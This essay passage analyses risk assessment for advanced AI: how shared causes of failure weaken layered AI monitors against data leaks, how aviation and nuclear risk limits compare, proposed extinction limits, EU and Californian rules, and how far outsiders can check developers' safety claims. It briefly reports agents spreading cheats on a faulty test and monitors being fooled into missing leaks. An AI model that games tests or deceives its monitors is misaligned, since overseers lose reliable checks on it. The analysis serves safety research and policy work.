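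Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating would start and spread in a company's own team of agents. They do show that an analyst should measure such a team's failure rate by testing the team itself. They also suggest that a reviewing agent should see other agents' rejected work only when it needs to.

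### Three safeguards that each miss one case in 100

Suppose a company protects its data with three AI monitors, and each misses one leak in 100. If their misses are independent, a leak gets past all three with probability 0.01³, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a cause that defeats all three, such as reasoning that convinces every monitor that the data are fake. The probability becomes

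0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001

The shared cause alone lets through one leak in 1,000, so the true risk is about a thousand times the figure that assumes independence. Even a much smaller overlap makes a large difference:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Leaks that get past all three monitors |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
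| All | 1 in 100 |

The risk stays below two in a million only if no more than about 1 miss in 10,000 has a shared cause. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 30,000 missed leaks with no shared cause among them. Each monitor misses only one leak in 100, so the company would have to stage 3 million leaks. With that many, it could test all three monitors together and show directly that fewer than one leak in a million gets through. Butler and Finelli argue that for programs, too, proving independence takes as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system.

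A more modest claim is much cheaper to support. The company could stage 10,000 leaks and give the second monitor only those that the first one missed, and the third only those that got past both. If the first misses 100, the second misses 20 of those, and the third misses 10 of those, the combined miss rate is

0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001

This calculation doesn't assume that the safeguards fail independently, because each rate is conditional on the failures before it. With ten leaks getting through, the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540.

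The company can also choose safeguards that are likely to fail for different reasons. In Anthropic's test, the monitor did better on the Mythos 5 run when it could not see the model's reasoning. It needed the reasoning on the internal research model's run, because little else in the transcript showed that the model had caused harm. Two copies of the monitor, one with the reasoning and one without, would together have flagged all three incidents.

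## How small the risk must be shown to be, and what developers have shown

In the last example, 10 of 10,000 staged leaks, or 1 in 1,000, got past all three monitors. Whether that is good enough depends on how often the assistant tries to leak and how many leaks the company will accept. If the assistant tries ten times a year, the company can expect one leak a century, but if it tries 10,000 times a year, the company can expect about ten leaks a year.

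The dispute over PRA also depends on what claim the assessment has to support. The kind of evidence that could establish "less than one leak a year" is nearly useless for establishing "less than a 1 in 100 million chance of human extinction a year."

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of risk limits from aviation and nuclear power. Under US aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". The NRC's benchmark for damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

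Aviation regulators reached their figure by dividing an overall limit among possible failures. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million flight-hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could cause such an accident, so they limited each to one per billion flight-hours.

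These limits use different units, and nobody can compare them without knowing the exposure, meaning how many hours, demands or reactors the limit applies to. If something goes wrong with probability p on each use, and there are n independent uses a year, the chance of at least one failure in the year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ n × p, when n × p is small

Suppose an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year and the world's fleet flies 50 million:

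| Limit | As stated | Over a year |
|---|---|---|
| One type of catastrophic failure, one airliner | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | about 1 in 330,000 |
| All 100 types, one airliner | 1 in 10 million per flight-hour | about 1 in 3,300 |
| All 100 types, whole fleet | 1 in 10 million per flight-hour | about 5 accidents |
| Core damage, one reactor | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Core damage, 100 reactors | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | about 1 in 100 |

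Over a year, the aviation rules allow a single airliner about three times the chance of disaster that the NRC's benchmark allows a single reactor, even though "one in a billion" sounds far stricter than "1 in 10,000". An airliner crash usually kills most of the people on board, whereas the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time.

### Russell's limits for extinction

Stuart Russell is one of the few people to have proposed a number for the acceptable chance of extinction from AI. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if society accepts a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports a talk in Munich where Russell gave 1 in a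 million for a meltdown and 1 in 100 million for extinction, similar to the risk from an asteroid. He told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be "zero".

Statistical evidence cannot establish a risk of zero, so only the other figures could serve as limits for a risk assessment. These rest on a loose comparison with nuclear meltdowns. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is 1,000 times as high as the 1 in 10 million that Russell starts from. If extinction should be 10 to 100 times less likely than a meltdown, as in the interview, the NRC's figure gives a limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year.

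On the other hand, Russell's limits are lenient when judged by expected deaths. If a meltdown would kill 1,000 people and has a one in a million chance of happening each year, it causes 0.001 expected deaths a year. A 1 in 100 million annual chance of killing 8 billion people causes 80. To reduce that to 0.001, the limit would have to be about 1 in 8 trillion.

Russell says AI is far over his limit, but by how much depends on the units. The Munich talk gives a factor of 10 million, which comes from dividing the 1 in 10 chance of extinction that some chief executives acknowledge by 1 in 100 million. The first figure has no time period and the second is per year. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports an estimate that does have a period. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at more than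 10%. Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or about 1% a year

Hubinger's estimate is about a million times Russell's looser limit and 1,000 to 10,000 times the limits derived from the NRC's figure. Anyone who believes it should therefore think the risk is much too high under any of these limits. But the estimate is a personal judgement with no track record behind it.

A yearly limit on extinction risk also has to cover all AI developers combined. The chairs who drafted the EU's safety rules for the most advanced models assumed the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. If ten companies each created a separate 1 in 100 million risk, the total would be 1 in 10 million. Regulators would have to divide up the limit, as they did for aircraft, and would probably have to divide it again whenever another company began building models this advanced.

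A service that handles a billion requests a day handles 365 billion a year, so a limit of 1 in 100 million a year allows each request about a 1 in 37 quintillion chance of causing extinction. By the rule of three, developers would have to observe the service for 300 million years without an extinction to show that it meets the limit. Any support for that claim therefore has to come from evidence about the steps that lead to extinction and from arguments about how they combine.

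Russell has also asked for limits that are easier to check. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he calls for setting an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. He told Handelsblatt that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aircraft, which should not touch the ground unless someone wants it to, but hard to define for a system with countless uses. He would therefore ban specific behaviours, such as a system copying itself without permission or advising terrorists on biological weapons. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) wanted developers to prove before release that their systems would not do such things, and any system that did to be taken off the market. He called these conditions necessary but not sufficient for safety.

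### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). Developers who sign it must identify the large-scale risks from each model, analyse them, and decide whether they are acceptable before putting it on the market. The European Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

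Measure 3.3 of the Code calls for risk modelling by "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define that term. Under Measure 3.4, signatories must also estimate how likely and how severe each risk is. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a PRA, but developers may give the estimates in words, such as "unlikely" instead of a probability.

The Code sets no maximum risk. Under Measure 1.1, developers write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, including a series of risk tiers and the safeguards that each tier requires. They must also estimate when their models will reach the next tier, and the Code mentions probability distributions for these estimates. A developer could therefore give a detailed probability forecast of when a dangerous ability will arrive but describe the chance that it causes harm with a single word.

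California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law gives no number for likelihood and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Two developers could both claim to comply even if one treated a 1 in 1,000 chance as material and the other counted only chances of at least 1 in 20.

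The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. It said in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month, with minimum standards for their internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. Neither an audit nor a control standard sets a limit on risk. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures, but can't certify that it met a risk limit if nobody has set one.

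### What developers claim

Most developers define their limits by what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues call these limits capability thresholds and note that they stand in for risk without measuring its likelihood or severity. Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. From the threshold, the developer would know when to act, but not how many people would try, how many would succeed anyway, or how much the safeguards would reduce the danger. Touzet and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that most public risk estimates measured capabilities.

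Some thresholds also depend on what other products can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a Meta framework whose thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of several threat scenarios. If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would uniquely enable it, even though attackers would have two models to choose from.

Other companies estimate marginal risk, which is how much risk a model adds to a baseline. Baselines include human performance, the company's previous model and competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in risk. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases can all pass while multiplying the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

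Anthropic has published reports that address the overall danger more directly. In its early 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, the company assessed whether the model might, of its own accord, act in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, partly because tests had found no consistent dangerous goals. One reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 a year and another 1 in 10 million. The first figure is 100,000 times Russell's looser limit for extinction and the second is ten times it, so a regulator could not use this wording to check the risk against a numerical limit.

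Company leaders give larger numbers in interviews. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that AI causes catastrophic harm at 25%, and Sundar Pichai of Google at 10%, according to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. Each report covers one model for a limited time, while the interview figures cover all the AI that anyone may build, so both could be right. But no published calculation connects the two. If Amodei is right, some future models must carry a substantial risk, and a series of "very low" ratings would not show when such a model had arrived.

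Developers publish numbers for common failures. OpenAI, for example, forecasts the rate at which a new model will misbehave in ordinary conversations, and those forecasts can be tested. For catastrophes, the public evidence consists mainly of capability tests, red-team results and arguments about safeguards.

### Which claims outsiders can check

The claims with the greatest consequences tend to be the hardest to reproduce, according to Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They list typical claims and what someone would need in order to check each one:

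- **"Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts."** An outsider could rerun this test with the prompts, the exact model version and the rules for judging answers. Developers often withhold some of these.
- **"Training reduced toxic outputs by 80%."** Checking this takes, among other things, the reward model (which scores outputs during training) and the evaluation pipeline, and developers almost never release either.
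- **"Experts found no significant help with biological weapons."** An outsider would need the test procedure and the definition of "significant". Developers almost never publish either, and some of the material would be dangerous to release.
- **"The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure."** The methods behind such conclusions are usually too vague for anyone to repeat.

An ordinary researcher can easily establish only the first of these claims, which is about a set of prompts. The last is closest to what a risk assessment has to show.

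Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, shows how far disclosure can currently go. The company published a technical report and a risk assessment, and its policy promises outside reviewers a less redacted version of its risk reports. The UK AI Security Institute and another British research group published their own evaluations of the model. But Vishwarupe and colleagues note that important parts of the risk assessment remained redacted and that the capability tests relied substantially on internal methods. An independent evaluation can support or undermine a developer's conclusion without repeating the developer's tests, but it can't reveal a mistake in a calculation that only the developer has seen.

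Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the strength of a published claim should depend on who can check it. Developers would publish their evidence when that is safe and show it to confidential reviewers when it is not. If confidential review is also impossible, they could describe the result but not use it to justify a release. The proposal covers papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference with no power over releases, but a regulator could apply the same rule to risk reports.

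### Should there be a numerical limit?

Supporters of numerical limits want a standard that developers can fail. If a regulator allows one serious data leak per million requests, a service with 40 leaks in 10 million requests is over the limit, whatever the developer concludes in its safety report. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave the choice of limits to policymakers.

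*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that because society has not agreed how much AI risk to tolerate, developers can use the language of safety engineering to describe thresholds that nobody can verify. The paper discusses the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who in the 1960s tried to infer from people's behavior how much risk they accept. Starr concluded that people tolerate roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. Most people have no say in whether a company builds a dangerous model, so Starr's reasoning implies a strict limit.

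Opponents expect a strict limit to lead developers to invent numbers. Littlewood and Strigini report that some engineers they respect reject probabilities for design faults altogether, as a waste of resources and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". The UK EPR's protection system suggests this fear is reasonable, because the design came to depend on a one-in-a-billion figure that nobody could substantiate. An AI developer who had to show an extinction risk below 1 in 100 million would have even more freedom to choose assumptions that gave the required answer.

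But the objection is much weaker for harms that happen often enough to count. If a limit applied to how often agents enter outside computer systems without permission, and companies had to report every case and the number of tasks, they would have little room to invent numbers. A limit on extinction risk might still be useful because it would expose how little anyone can show. If nobody knows what happens when a safety argument is wrong, even 99.9% confidence in the argument shows only that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000, which is far above Russell's limit. Littlewood and Strigini regard such a result as a benefit of using probabilities, because it shows the public how limited the grounds for confidence are.

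Touzet and colleagues looked at five other industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. For AI, a guarantee might come from keeping a model physically disconnected from dangerous equipment. A guarantee based on the model itself is much harder to get, so they also call for research into AI that developers can verify.

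If a developer can't demonstrate that a system meets a target, Littlewood and Strigini see three options. Society can do without the system, use it with limited confidence that it is safe enough, or set a weaker target, at least for the first years of use. They think setting a weaker target should be an open social and political decision about acceptable risk. They criticise keeping a strict target on paper and then approving the system by a method that can't show it has met the target.

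A weaker target is easiest to defend when early failures are small and people can learn from them, as with driverless cars. A government might allow an AI agent that issues refunds one costly error in 1,000 cases for a year and then tighten the limit. There can be no trial period for extinction, so accepting a weaker target would mean accepting the risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Under the EU's Code, the developer makes the first decision about what risk is acceptable, and must describe whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on its decision to go ahead.
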